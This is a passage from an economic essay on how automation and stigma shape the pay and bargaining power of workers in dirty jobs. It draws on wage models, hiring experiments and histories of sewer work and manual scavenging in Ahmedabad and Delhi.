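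The measured changes in expertise were small in the occupations that include much of the dirty work. Between 1980 and 2018, expertise requirements fell in only two of twelve broad occupational groups: farming and mining, and cleaning and protective services. Given the average relationship between skill and pay, the fall in the cleaning group would account for a wage drop of less than 1% over the whole period. Changes in expertise alone explained under 4% of the differences in wage growth among the 303 occupations. So the mechanism looks real, but other factors must explain most of what cleaners earn.

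### A machine nobody has bought yet

The clerks' pay changed after the software arrived, but a machine may also lower wages before an employer buys it. Leduc and Liu (2024) argue this in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, using a model in which employers and job seekers spend time and money looking for each other. An earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), sets out the steps. An employer with an unfilled post first learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the employer buys the robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise the employer advertises, and if nobody suitable turns up, the option to automate is still there next time. If wage talks fail, the employer is left with an empty post, and the option to automate makes that less of a problem, so the employer can offer a lower wage.

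In the formula, R falls. Suppose the invented city learns that it could buy automated trucks at a cost of $20 an hour for each loader they replace. The loader's minimum is still $17, but the gap shrinks from $13 to $3, and her wage falls from $23.50 to $18.50. She earns $5 an hour less for the same work, although no machine has arrived.

In Leduc and Liu's model, employers automate vacant jobs, not occupied ones. A version in which they automated existing jobs fit the American data much worse. Jobs that people avoid or soon leave are vacant more often. This used to give the workers willing to do them some leverage, because employers could not easily find anyone else, but they lose that leverage if a machine can fill the vacancy. Under this model, the threat of automation should therefore be stronger in stigmatized jobs, but nobody has tested whether it is.

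The share of national income going to American workers fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu's plain-language account of their model, estimates that the share would have been about 59.5% in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average, which would make automation responsible for roughly half the fall. Automation also raises employment in the model, because employers create more jobs when they know they can fill them with either a worker or a machine.

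This evidence is weaker than it may look. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to national figures on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, then used it to calculate what would have happened without more automation. They did not observe the threat of automation being used in actual wage negotiations. The model also assumes that all workers are alike and that robots are perfect substitutes for them. Other changes, including the decline of unions and the spread of outsourcing, also weakened American workers in those years, and the model's estimate of automation's effect may include some of theirs.

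*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) provides a more direct test, using data from German manufacturing. It estimates the wage markdown, the gap between what a worker's last hour adds to the employer's revenue and what the worker is paid for it. To do this, it compares how much a plant's output responds to extra labor with the share of revenue the plant spends on wages, after correcting for any power to overcharge customers. Between 1997 and 2018, workers received 79 cents of the last euro they brought in at the average plant and 89 cents at the median plant. Of the three job types, routine jobs had the highest average, at 77 cents, compared with 62 cents for nonroutine cognitive jobs and 50 cents for nonroutine manual jobs. Nonroutine manual jobs are probably the closest match in these data to the work that remains after automation.

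Byambasuren then tested whether the markdown grew faster in districts more exposed to robots in the car industry. Since local conditions might drive both, the study used robot adoption in six other European countries to isolate the part of the exposure that came from the technology. Across all workers, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The study then split the results by type of work, by East and West Germany, and by union coverage. The effect stood out for routine workers in East German districts with below-median union coverage, where one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the ratio of their productivity to their pay by 0.05. A worker starting at the national average for routine jobs would lose about three more cents of each additional euro they produce. In districts with strong unions, the estimates were about a tenth as large and not statistically significant.

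The explanation is plausible because East Germans have fewer employers to choose from and tend not to move west for work, so they have less to fall back on when they bargain with an employer. But the split produces twelve groups, and even if robots had no effect on any of them, chance alone would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. The result survived some changes of method, but it lost its significance under the stricter standard of error when Byambasuren added robots in other industries. The effects on wages themselves were not significant either, so any widening of the gap may have come from productivity rising while pay did not. I count this as modest support for the threat mechanism, and only where workers already have little bargaining power.

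In the United States, by contrast, *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019) found that workers in more automatable occupations earned less, even where employers had not adopted the technology, and that this penalty was larger where unions were stronger. Experience also brought these workers a smaller raise. The paper combined a large household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work.

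The formula gives one way to reconcile the two studies. When R falls by $10, the wage falls by b times $10. A worker whose union wins half the gap loses $5, and a worker with no union and a tenth of the gap loses $1. Members of strong unions therefore have more to lose, which fits Arnoud's result. But a union can also stop R from falling if a contract or a works council makes it slow or expensive to replace people. German employers have to share many workplace decisions with elected works councils, and American employers mostly don't. On this reading, a union can protect its members from the threat of replacement if it has a say over the introduction of machines, but not if it bargains only over pay. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

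However, workers in a threatened trade can earn more. In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) studied American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, as motor trucks began to threaten their trade. The number of teamsters fell, while their average age and wages rose. Wages rise because new workers want extra pay for the risk of learning a trade that may soon be worthless. According to the NBER's summary of the study, *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption*, young people become less likely to enter such a trade, while older workers may become more likely to.

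An invented example shows why age matters. A 25-year-old teamster expects to work for 30 years. There is an even chance that trucks will arrive in ten years, and if they do, she will earn $3 an hour less for the remaining 20. Ignoring interest, her expected loss equals $3 an hour over the first ten years, so she needs a premium of that size to take the job. A 55-year-old who plans to retire in ten years needs no premium. Both receive the higher wage because employers have to pay it to attract some young recruits, and the older worker gains more.

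In a 2024 version, Cavounidis and colleagues added present-day truck drivers facing self-driving trucks and occupations threatened by computers, and again found higher wages, lower employment and an older workforce. This is hard to reconcile with Arnoud, who found lower wages in automatable occupations.

Timing may explain part of the difference. In Leduc and Liu's model, employers can already buy the robot, so the threat to automate is credible in wage talks. The teamsters' employers could not yet replace them with trucks on any scale, and recruits were getting scarce. If both accounts are right, pay in a trade could rise while a machine is expected and fall once employers can buy it. The premium also depends on young people having other options, so employers in trades that recruit people shut out of other work, as many stigmatized trades do, may never have to pay it.

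The threat of automation can push wages down only so far. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall towards the cost of the AI system that could do them. As wages fall, automation saves less, until no firm finds it worthwhile. The remaining workers keep their jobs but earn little more than the AI system costs. The formula treats o as fixed, which is reasonable for one city buying trucks. If many occupations automate at once, o also falls, and so does the floor under every wage.

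### Strikes and votes

In the models so far, employers have had most of the bargaining power, but workers have some too. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall described the conditions under which a group of workers can raise its pay without losing many jobs. His rules of derived demand start from the fact that employers want labor only for what it produces. A group is in a strong position when employers have no good substitute for it, when customers will keep buying at a higher price, when its wages are a small part of total cost, and when suppliers of the other inputs can't easily sell elsewhere and so have to absorb some of the increase.

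Refuse collectors have bargaining power because a city can't do without their service. Mechanization strengthens their position by reducing labor's share of the cost. In a hypothetical example, if a hand crew accounts for 60% of the cost of a round, a 10% raise adds 6% to the bill. If the lone driver of an automated truck accounts for 30%, the same raise adds 3%, so the city has less reason to fight it.

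The economist John Hicks later showed that a small share of costs helps only under a condition. When the supply of other inputs is unlimited at a given price, the percentage of jobs lost for each 1% rise in wages is

(1 − s)σ + sη

where s is labor's share of costs, σ measures how easily the employer can substitute machines for workers, and η measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises. Suppose η is 0.3, because people need their bins emptied. If machines are a poor substitute, with σ at 0.1, then cutting labor's share from 60% to 30% lowers the result from 0.22 to 0.16, and drivers can ask for more at less risk. If machines are a good substitute, with σ at 0.8, the same change raises it from 0.50 to 0.65.

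Making up a small share of costs helps workers only when customers can do without the product more easily than the employer can do without the workers. That condition is hard to meet in essential dirty work, because customers can hardly do without it. The driver's security therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the driver is to replace.

When each worker serves more homes, a union can afford a longer strike. A hypothetical city of 90,000 homes might need 300 hand workers, or 90 drivers with automated trucks. Either group can stop the whole service by striking. At $100 a day in strike pay, the union spends $30,000 a day to support the hand workers and $9,000 to support the drivers, so the drivers can hold out more than three times as long on the same fund. But the city also needs only 90 replacements instead of 300. A license requirement makes those replacements harder to find, and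 without one the drivers' advantage could disappear.

Automation does, however, leave the workers with fewer votes in local elections. If each worker brings one relative to the polls, the hand workers have 600 votes and the drivers 180. A council candidate in a close race might well court 600 voters and ignore 180. This matters most where the law bars public employees from striking, as it does in many American states, because politics is then their main remaining way to press their demands. Automation also shifts the balance of votes inside the union. Loaders outnumbered drivers two to one on the old crews. If three drivers and one helper remain, the drivers decide what the union asks for, and they may not make the helper's pay their top priority.

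In Germany, some workers who could strike effectively were weak in politics. Byambasuren describes how unions for particular occupations there represented skilled or hard-to-replace workers and bargained separately. In 2015 parliament passed a "unity law" that undermined this arrangement. Employers' associations backed the law because they feared these unions' strikes and wage demands, and large unions backed it, arguing that it would narrow the gap between high- and low-skilled workers. The workers in the occupational unions could stop production, but they had too few votes to resist both groups.

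A union can also choose to give up jobs for higher pay, as American coal miners did in their 1950 agreement, when they accepted machines in return for better wages and benefits. Workers who leave under such a deal no longer vote in the union.

### Four workers compared

In the invented refuse example, the licensed operator drives an automated truck and could earn $20 an hour with that license at another employer. The agency helper collects what the truck leaves behind, has no union, and could lose the work to a machine or a cheaper contractor.

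| Worker (invented numbers) | o | d | R | b | Wage | Wage net of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand crew, no machine available | 15 | 2 | 30 | 0.5 | $23.50 | $21.50 |
| Hand crew, machine available but not bought | 15 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | $18.50 | $16.50 |
| Licensed operator | 20 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.5 | $27.75 | $27.25 |
| Agency helper | 15 | 3 | 20 | 0.2 | $18.40 | $15.40 |

The helper earns 10 cents less than the hand crew under threat, but is $1.10 worse off once the dirtier work is counted, because the helper now handles only sofas and burst bags. The operator earns $4.25 more than the old hand crew and is $5.75 better off once the cleaner work is counted.

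The operator gains $2.50 from the better outside wage, another $2.50 from the higher R, and 75 cents from the cleaner work. The public would notice the cleaner work, but it contributes least. The higher R is the least secure assumption, because it supposes that nobody sells a driverless truck. The operator stays ahead of the old hand crew only while R is above $23.50. If a driverless truck lowered R to $20, the city would not be willing to pay the operator's minimum of $20.50, and the job would end.

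The result for the helper depends on two assumptions that reinforce each other. If the helper has a union that wins half the gap, net pay rises by only 60 cents, to $16, because there is almost no gap to share. If the helper has no union but R is restored to $30, say by a contract that forbids replacing helpers, net pay rises by $2, to $17.40. With both changes, it rises by $5.60, to $21, nearly what the hand crew had before the machine.

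## Experiments and career records: whether stigma follows the worker

The wage examples for refuse workers assumed that anyone could leave for a clean job at $15 an hour, whatever they had done before. Research suggests that this is too optimistic, because new employers hold a past dirty job against applicants. Alsup (2026), in *‘Dirty job’ stigma costs workers $100K in earnings over career lifetime*, describes three studies of this by the management researchers Junhui Yang, Brian Swider and Yanran Fang, whose paper is for the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Bergman and Chalkley described the "stickiness" of dirty work in 2007, grouping it with other stigmas that stay with people after the cause has gone.

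### Pay after leaving a dirty job

In career records, people who had done dirty work earned on average 7% less a year in later jobs than people who had not. Their later jobs also had lower prestige, and they spent longer unemployed. Each additional year of dirty work predicted a 1% drop in later annual income, and each additional dirty job a 3% drop. Yang and colleagues estimate that an average earner loses about $104,000 over a career, or roughly 7% of a $50,000 salary over 30 years.

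Records like these can't easily separate stigma from other causes. People who take dirty jobs often had few choices and might have earned less later anyway. Ten years of dredging sewers also teaches little that most other employers need, so later pay could be lower without any prejudice. The larger losses after more years of dirty work fit all three explanations.

An experiment with 300 managers is more convincing because it compared equally qualified candidates. Managers rated candidates who had once held a dirty job as a worse fit and were less likely to recommend them for an interview. Among candidates who received an offer, those who had done dirty work were offered $1,877 less on average. That figure excludes candidates the managers rejected, so it probably understates the total cost of the stigma.

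On a $50,000 salary, $1,877 is just under 4%, or about half the gap in the career records. Some of the other half may come from workers being turned away more often and settling for worse jobs, and some may have nothing to do with stigma. The researchers count special education teachers and paparazzi as dirty workers, alongside janitors and meatpackers, so the average may be a poor estimate of what a refuse collector loses.

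### A weaker outside option

In the wage formula, a stigmatized record lowers o, the outside wage, which also lowers pay in the worker's current job. For the invented loader on a hand crew, a 7% cut in the outside wage, from $15 to $13.95, lowers her pay on the crew from $23.50 to about $22.98. Her pay falls only half as much as her outside wage because her union wins half of the gap. The agency helper wins only a fifth of the gap, so the helper's pay falls 84 cents, from $18.40 to $17.56. Their pay can fall this way even if their own employer respects them, as long as it knows that other employers don't.

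The loss may also grow with time in the job. If each year of dirty work really cuts later pay by 1%, a helper who stays for ten years earns $17.20 but could get about $13.50 elsewhere. Experience would then weaken a worker's alternatives, which it usually improves.

Many workers hide the job to avoid the penalty. In one of the three studies, 55% of participants knew that employers held negative stereotypes about them, 34% reported shame and lower self-respect because of their work history, and 53% had concealed or misrepresented that history. Concealment may restore part of a worker's outside option, but it also hides useful experience, such as a refuse driver's six years of safe driving.

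Yang and colleagues recommend that workers describe the skills and motivation their job required, a form of taint management aimed at employers. Working with a machine could make this easier, because managers in other industries know what it means to operate a hydraulic lift. But the career records and the manager experiment compare work histories that include dirty work with ones that don't, without separating hand work from machine work, so they can't show whether a manager would treat a truck operator better than a loader.

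The findings apply more directly to people who lose their jobs to the machine. When the invented city lays off five loaders, all five look for work with refuse collection on their records. The layoffs also affect the loader who stays, because the employers most willing to overlook such a record now have five more applicants.

### Refusing the task in private

Workers will give up a lot of money to avoid a stigmatized task. In Oh's experiments in Odisha, many laborers refused work linked to another caste. Some refused even when ten minutes of it would have earned them ten times their daily wage, close to a month's earnings in the slack farming season.

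The men had good reason to answer honestly, because one answer would determine whether each of them got a job. In the main experiment each man accepted or rejected 32 offers, which covered eight extra tasks at four lengths between 10 and 90 minutes. Dice and scratch cards then picked one offer. If he had accepted it, he could work a five-hour day for 300 rupees, and otherwise he got no job.

To test whether the men worried about their reputations, Oh varied what other people would learn about their choices. In some villages, surveyors told the men that a coming village meeting would discuss all of them. In others, surveyors promised to reveal only whether a man was willing to wash farm tools, a task not linked to caste. Refusals were similar in both groups of villages.

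The men's later behavior complicates this a little. Only 67% of those whose selected offer was one they had accepted completed the job. Absence is common in casual work in the region, but the men were especially likely to drop out when the task belonged to another caste, and the gap between these tasks and others was wider than in their stated choices. Oh suggests that some men may have understated their aversion, while others may have changed their minds after thinking about the offer or discussing it. Other people's opinions may therefore have had some influence after all.

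Automation often makes a worker harder to see, for example by putting a driver in a closed cab. This could remove much of the stigma that comes from neighbors' opinions, but it would not have been enough for many of these men, who refused even when nobody would know. This fits the survey in which a third of the people with dirty work histories reported shame, which concealing the job from employers does not address.

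Oh's experiment provides limited evidence about remaining workers because it excluded men whose main job was already linked to a caste. Its sample covers possible recruits, not people who sweep latrines for a living. The tasks were also all simple and manual. Letting men clean a latrine with a pressure washer from several meters away would test whether a tool weakens the link between the task and the caste.

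### Changing what outsiders think

In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people see stigmatized jobs, rather than the jobs themselves, using interactive fiction, a text story in which the reader's choices affect the plot. They recruited 100 people in China, with an average age of 25.5 and no experience of the jobs in question, and randomly assigned 25 to each of four occupations: janitor, caregiver, police officer and firefighter. OpenAI's GPT-4o took each participant through a working day, including insults from the public and trouble at home, and adapted the story to the participant's decisions.

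Participants answered the same questions about the occupation before and after the story. Their understanding of janitors' and caregivers' jobs improved significantly on every part of the questionnaire. Their view of the value of police officers' and firefighters' jobs did not change significantly, and neither did their view of firefighters' stress and risk. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the good reputation these jobs already had.

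This is reasonable evidence that the story taught people something about the work, but weak evidence that it reduced stigma. Everyone received a story, so there was no untreated group to show how much answers would shift just from answering the questions twice. Participants reported a lot of empathy and closeness to the workers, but the researchers measured these feelings only afterwards, so it is unclear how much the story increased them. The researchers decided against the usual social distance scale, which measures how much contact people would accept with a group. They also relied on self-reports and did not check whether the effect lasted.

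One of the 15 participants interviewed, a woman who had played a firefighter, said the story might increase empathy but also make people more reluctant to do the job or let a relative do it. If she is right, a campaign could raise an occupation's status while making it harder to recruit for. That might raise the pay of those who stay, unless the employer can automate the work.

The jobs in the stories stayed the same, so the experiment can't show how automation affects respect, but it does suggest one way automation might reduce it. Several participants had known little about the work because they had hardly ever met anyone who did it, and the public has even fewer chances to learn from a lone driver behind a windscreen. The same method could cheaply test the effect of a machine by giving half the participants a story about a janitor's day with a cleaning robot and the other half the same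 story without the robot.

### Respect and pay for people who use machines

No experiment appears to have taken a stigmatized manual job, varied whether the worker does it by hand or with a machine, and measured respect, fair pay or blame. The closest experiments are about workers who use AI tools. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 people, who consistently chose lower pay for workers who used AI. They did so whatever they thought of the quality of the work, and also when they set real payments for gig workers.

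Kim and colleagues trace the penalty to the beliefs that AI users put in less effort and that they have less agency, meaning that the main intellectual or creative contribution came from somewhere else.

Experiments also suggest that people respect workers less for using AI. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, about 1,200 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent, regardless of the employee's age, gender or type of job. In another experiment in the series, summarized in a poster by Reif (2024), 497 people considered how others would see them if they used either an AI tool or a "dashboard" tool. Those with the AI tool expected worse judgments and were less willing to tell anyone about it, much as former dirty workers hide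 their old jobs.

The belief about effort seems most likely to carry over to dirty work. Someone who thinks that refuse loaders earn their money by lifting may think that a driver with a joystick deserves less, even if the driver serves three times as many homes. The belief about agency probably matters less, because few people credit a loader with a creative contribution.

There are also reasons to expect no penalty. People may see a machine that keeps a worker out of sewage as decent treatment rather than a shortcut. The respect experiment compared AI with another software tool, so the penalty it found may reflect suspicion of AI in particular. In that case, a hydraulic arm might not bring the penalty that a camera system choosing the driver's route would.

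If a penalty exists, an employment contract that rules out pay cuts is probably the best protection. Kim and colleagues found that the penalty shrank under such contracts. Workers who kept creative control over the main task also recovered most of the lost pay, but refuse drivers can seldom keep that control.

A direct test could build on the experiment with 300 managers. Each manager would see the same application except for one line, which would give the candidate six years' experience as a refuse loader, as the operator of an automated refuse truck, or as the operator of a similar lifting machine in a warehouse. All the candidates would hold the same license, since managers might pay extra for one. If the truck operator received the same offers as the loader, the stigma would come from the refuse trade, and the machine would not have reduced it. If the offers matched the warehouse operator's,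 the machine would have removed the stigma, at least for employers.

Members of the public could then rate the same three workers for respect and fair pay, and say how far each was to blame for an accident. Valtorta, Baldissarri and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dirty jobs and dehumanization of workers* that physical, social and moral taint each lead people to dehumanize workers in a different way. A single score for respect could hide both changes if raters stopped thinking of the driver as dirty and started thinking of the driver as part of the truck.

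## Sewers and sweepers in Indian cities

Some Indian cities have changed how they remove human waste while leaving the work to the same groups of people. Ahmedabad, a textile city in western India, has one of the longest records of this. *Coprology and Caste* (Tam 2012) follows the city's sweepers from the 1880s, when they carried excrement out of the city by hand, to the 2000s, when they cleared its sewers by hand.

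### Ahmedabad before the sewers

Most houses had dry latrines, without a flush. Sweepers scraped them out every day, carried the waste on their heads in leaking baskets, and carted it to the river or beyond the city walls. The sweepers belonged to a caste called Bhangi, a derogatory name that Tam keeps because it refers specifically to sweeping. Higher castes treated them as untouchable and believed contact with them, or anything they had touched, was polluting.

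Neighborhoods hired the sweepers privately, and the stigma that degraded them also kept competitors away. The whole city therefore depended on the sweepers, and higher castes resented this dependence. The sweepers also sold the waste to farmers as manure, though Tam infers this from evidence about Delhi and from Ahmedabad's later plans to take over the revenue.

In 1886 Ranchhodlal Chhotalal, a mill owner who headed Ahmedabad's municipal government, proposed underground sewers to lower the city's death rate. He mentioned the sweepers only to complain that they didn't clean well enough. Theodore Hope, a British civil servant, thought the people of Ahmedabad too poor and too ignorant for sewers. His letter also made two points that Chhotalal had left out: sewers would end the removal of waste by hand, and every house ought to be on the same system. Sharing a system was a sensitive matter in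 a city where upper castes had at first refused to share piped drinking water with lower ones.

Opponents circulated Hope's letter even though it insulted them. Residents held daily protest meetings, and at one the crowd pelted Chhotalal with garbage and stones. Tam argues that the opponents were defending caste, because sweepers who lost their work might take up other castes' trades. That is plausible, but the objections she quotes are mostly about health and practicality, such as a fear that sewer gas would poison the streets.

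The municipality voted to improve hand removal instead. The Bombay government, which ruled the region, refused to allow this, and in 1888 the city agreed to an experimental sewer. Builders finished it in 1893 in the ward that had objected most. Residents there soon asked for connections, and by 1930 sewers served the whole of the old walled city.

### From sweeping latrines to clearing pipes

The engineers had not planned for anyone to do dirty work in the sewers. Walter Ducat, who drew up the first scheme, thought a small flush of water would clear the pipes. Baldwin Latham, who designed the sewers, expected workers to walk through them as inspectors, and he made some sewers six feet across. He made the manholes only about a foot across on average, by Tam's figures, because inspectors would pass through quickly and have no waste to haul up.

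Residents threw solid waste into the sewers, as they had into the street. Factories added chemicals, and after a prohibition law in 1949 people used the drains to get rid of liquor pouches. The pipes clogged, and the city sent in sweepers to unblock them. Men in loincloths went down on ropes and filled buckets with hardened sewage, spending about two hours in each manhole. Most of Latham's ventilation shafts later disappeared, so lethal gases could build up.

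These men did the manual work that remained after sewers replaced most of the carrying. There was less of this work, but it was much worse. Tam also expects people with flush latrines to become more easily disgusted by excrement, which would produce the contrast effect that Ashforth and Kreiner predict.

The sweepers lost income first. From 1884, even before the sewers, the city expected them to deliver the waste to municipal carts, and Chhotalal hoped the sewers would bring the municipality "a handsome revenue" from what was left. They also lost leverage. They had been able to bargain with each household separately, but as private employers dwindled, the municipality became almost their only employer. In September 1911, after two months without pay, they went on strike. The authorities jailed three leaders for a month with hard labor, and the strike ended only when the city brought in sanitation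 workers from other towns. The sweepers then got their back pay, but they had learned that although stigma kept other castes from taking their jobs, sweepers from elsewhere could still replace them.

Sewer workers still kept some power, and a 1946 strike over assaults and insults from officials won them five rupees more. But they had become less visible than the sweepers who came to the back door every morning and could make a household notice a grievance. They worked underground, mostly at night, and residents who saw only overflowing manholes blamed the workers' incompetence.

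The caste label stayed. According to Tam, the municipality hired only Bhangis for sanitation and refused to hire them for anything else, though her source is research on Delhi. Some Hindu reformers of the time held that sweepers were untouchable because they handled excrement every day. If they were right, ending the contact should have ended the stigma. The Ahmedabad case can't test this because the contact never ended, and it got worse for the men in the manholes.

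### Delhi's overseers and contractors

Delhi's sweepers lost much the same things, though sewers were not the cause. *Marks of Capital* (Prashad 1995) describes how each sweeper had an exclusive right to a neighborhood's refuse and could sell or mortgage that right. Households paid in food, cash and festival gifts, and the sweepers sold the manure. If a household mistreated its sweeper, no other sweeper would remove its refuse. The sweepers went on strike to defend this arrangement in 1873 and 1876, and won both times.

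The municipality then built up its own carts and depots, and from December 1884 it allowed only its own employees to remove excrement. Until 1885 it had paid neighborhood sweepers one rupee a month on top of what they earned from households and manure. It then raised this to four rupees a month but forbade private work, and officials conceded that the sweepers now earned far less than before. In 1888 it introduced fines of up to ten rupees, or two and a half months' pay, for neglecting the work, and then halved the wage. The sweepers struck in 1889 and lost. Wealthy Indians, whose support had helped the sweepers in the 1870s, sided with the city.

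From then on the sweepers worked under overseers or private contractors. The city had promoted some sweepers to overseer in the 1870s, but in 1888 it decided to appoint men of other castes and came to favor army pensioners. By 1933 a new sweeper paid an overseer about two months' wages to get a job, and a full-time sweeper earning 13 rupees a month paid the overseer one rupee a month to keep it.

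In Delhi, carts, depots and fines had the effect that Tam attributes largely to sewers in Ahmedabad. The municipal takeover probably weakened the workers' bargaining position more than the technology did, and a city could in principle have built sewers without a takeover.

Prashad also explains why Delhi kept using so much hand labor. After the British made the city their capital in 1911, officials wanted sanitation on a European scale but didn't get the money for it. The municipality preferred the lowest bidder. One contractor in 1933 received 110 rupees a month to clear part of a ward. He spent 45 on bullocks, 30 on two carters and 10 on a bribe to the overseer, and kept 20, which left about 5 for all other costs, including the sweepers who loaded the carts. Such a contractor could increase his profit by overloading carts or cutting wages, but he couldn't buy better equipment. The city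 had no reason to buy any while the work cost so little. Prashad calls the result "undertechnologized". He doesn't compare the price of machines with the cost of labor, so he can't show that Delhi could have afforded to mechanize.

Tam makes a similar charge against modern Ahmedabad. By 2009 electronic controllers were running the city's pumping stations, while men still cleared the pipes with buckets. She blames a lack of political will, since new treatment plants impress voters and sewer workers had nobody to speak for them. The city did buy suction machines in the 1990s, after a national ban on removing waste by hand, but Tam reports that they failed. Some were too weak to clear the blockages, others broke the old pipes, and many streets were too narrow for them. The men also had no protective clothing, which these engineering problems, though real, don't explain.

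### Owning a job

Delhi's sweepers never entirely gave up the idea that the work belonged to them. *Sanitizing Sociality* (Kutty 2024) draws on fieldwork in the early twenty-first century among the Balmikis, the caste that supplies most of the city's sanitation workers. Kutty calls their arrangement "proprietary livelihood" because people in effect own their jobs rather than sell their labor on a market. He found this among informal workers and among municipal employees, whom managers could not simply hire and fire.

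Owning the job gave these workers security in a city where losing paid work could be disastrous, and the fear of privatization made them hold on to it more tightly. Middle-class homeowners' associations wanted cleaner streets and tried to turn the informal sweepers into supervised wage workers. Kutty argues that this would destroy much of the community's wealth, because that wealth consisted of claims to the work. He acknowledges that such practices can obstruct public services and often involve violence against other poor people. One chapter links these practices to an organized crime leader.

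The dissertation doesn't try to measure how common the practice is. But if it is at all widespread, pay figures understate what these workers lose to automation. A sweeper with a neighborhood of her own who moves to a salaried job beside a machine, at the same monthly pay, has lost an asset.

### The bans and Delhi's trucks

In 1993, India banned building dry latrines and employing people to clean them, work known as manual scavenging. A second law took effect on 6 December 2013, according to Odisha Diary's *332 Sanitation Worker Deaths Reported in 18 States, UTs* (2026). Tam describes an unintended result of the first ban in Ahmedabad. Officials went on using the same workers through chains of contractors, so the workers lost their direct legal tie to the city and with it the ability to form unions, claim benefits or demand the minimum wage.

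Delhi tried making the workers owners of the machines. In February 2019 the city launched 200 small sewer-cleaning trucks, and officials called the new owners "sani-entrepreneurs", according to The Wire's *Delhi CM Arvind Kejriwal flags off 200 sewer cleaning machines*. Firstpost's *Delhi mechanises sewer cleaning* reports that the contracts to buy and run the trucks went to families of manual scavengers. It gives a projected income of nearly 200,000 rupees a month for each owner, of which about 80,000 would go to the bank.

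The projection depended on one customer, the Delhi Jal Board, which runs the city's water and sewers. Each truck cost about 4 million rupees, and ZEE5's *Delhi LG directs Kejriwal govt to clear all dues* reports that a state bank lent up to 90% and the owner paid the rest. When the city stopped paying its bills, the owners still owed the bank, and their workers went several months without wages. On these figures, five missed payments would leave an owner 400,000 rupees behind on the loan, as much as the original deposit. The lieutenant governor, the central government's appointee in Delhi, eventually ordered the city to pay. He was often at odds with the city government, so the account warrants some caution.

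The owners employed more than 1,000 workers, or about five per truck. So the scheme turned a few people from a stigmatized caste into business owners and left most of the others working for small contractors with unreliable income. These reports include a forecast of the owners' earnings and complaints from the workers, but no measured earnings for either group.

The trucks did not keep people out of the sewers either. In September 2022 Rohit Kumar died while cleaning a sewer in outer Delhi, and Newslaundry's *Delhi says it has no manual scavengers* (2022) counted about 46 such deaths in the city in five years, though some predate the trucks. The Patriot's *Manual scavengers in Delhi remain trapped despite safety schemes and mechanisation push* reports that contractors still hire people to do the work by hand because it keeps costs down, which is much the same reasoning as the bullock contractor's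 in 1933.

Robots may do better where a suction truck can't work. The Kerala company Genrobotics introduced the best-known Indian model, Bandicoot, in 2018. An operator on the street lowers a jointed unit into the manhole and steers it by camera to scoop out the waste. The job is much cleaner and safer for the worker, but a robot bought through the lowest-bid system would have to compete on cost with the same cheap labor.

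### Deaths, caste and the national scheme

The central government launched NAMASTE, a national mechanization program, in July 2023. It pays for training, safety equipment and health insurance and helps finance machines. By April 2026, it had verified 89,248 sewer and septic tank workers and given protective kits to 87,037 of them, according to News On AIR's *NAMASTE Scheme achieves milestone in advancing dignity and safety of sanitation workers* (2026). Distributing kits is easier than mechanizing the work, and it does not keep workers out of sewers. The government has set no deadline for full mechanization.

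NDTV's *Nearly 500 Died While Cleaning Sewers Or Septic Tanks Since 2019* reports the official count of deaths:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 34 | 62 | 88 | 65 | 54 | 47 | 16 |

By 20 October, 31 sewer and septic tank cleaning deaths had been reported in 2026, six of them in Delhi. Families had received full compensation in only nine of the 31 cases (Pandey, 2026, *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026*).

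Reported deaths have fallen each year since 2022, as they would if mechanization were working, but the fall began before the national program could have had much effect, and the count is disputed. The government reports 332 deaths from January 2021 to June 2026. Safai Karmachari Andolan, a movement of sanitation workers, counts 593 for the same period, according to The Mooknayak's *Stop Killing Us*. With a gap that large, a change in reporting could account for much of the apparent decline.

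The government also says that none of these deaths was due to manual scavenging. In law, that term covers handling undecomposed excrement from insanitary latrines, open drains and similar places. Sending someone into a sewer without the required equipment is a separate offense, "hazardous cleaning". A survey of every district in 2024–25 found no manual scavengers, although earlier surveys had identified 58,098. These official findings also affect workers' prospects. After declaring that the city had no manual scavengers, Delhi's government ran no program to help them into other work, according to Newslaundry.

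In government figures from December 2024, 37,060 of 54,574 verified sewer and septic tank workers came from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups once treated as untouchable (NDTV, *Over 67% Sewer, Septic Tank Workers From Scheduled Caste*, 2024). That is 68%, about four times these castes' share of the population in the 2011 census. Only 8% of the workers came from outside the groups that the state classes as disadvantaged. Officials maintain that sewer cleaning is an occupation and has nothing to do with caste. The figures don't separate truck operators from manual workers, so they can't show whether machines have drawn in workers from other castes.

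### Whether to mechanize first

The case for mechanizing quickly is that people are dying in a job that engineers wanted to abolish in the 1880s. Safai Karmachari Andolan, whose members do this work or belong to the communities that do, campaigns against sending anyone into a sewer. That makes it hard for outsiders to claim that sanitation workers as a group want to keep the job as it is.

The experience of workers who have already lost their jobs is a reason for caution. The Mooknayak reported that contract sewer workers in Delhi were suddenly dismissed, some after more than ten years' service and many still waiting for wages. A citizens' jury recommended reinstating them and paying what they were owed. Stigma may do more harm to workers who leave the sewers without savings and whose caste employers associate with filth, because they no longer earn a wage to offset it. Oh's experiment in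 Odisha suggests that people can hold such associations strongly even in private.

This is a good argument against dismissing people but a poor one for sending them down manholes, because a city can replace a wage but cannot make up for a death. Replacing wages would also cost a modest amount for a large city. Guaranteeing 2,000 displaced workers in Delhi 25,000 rupees a month for two years would cost 1.2 billion rupees, the price of about 300 of the city's sewer trucks.

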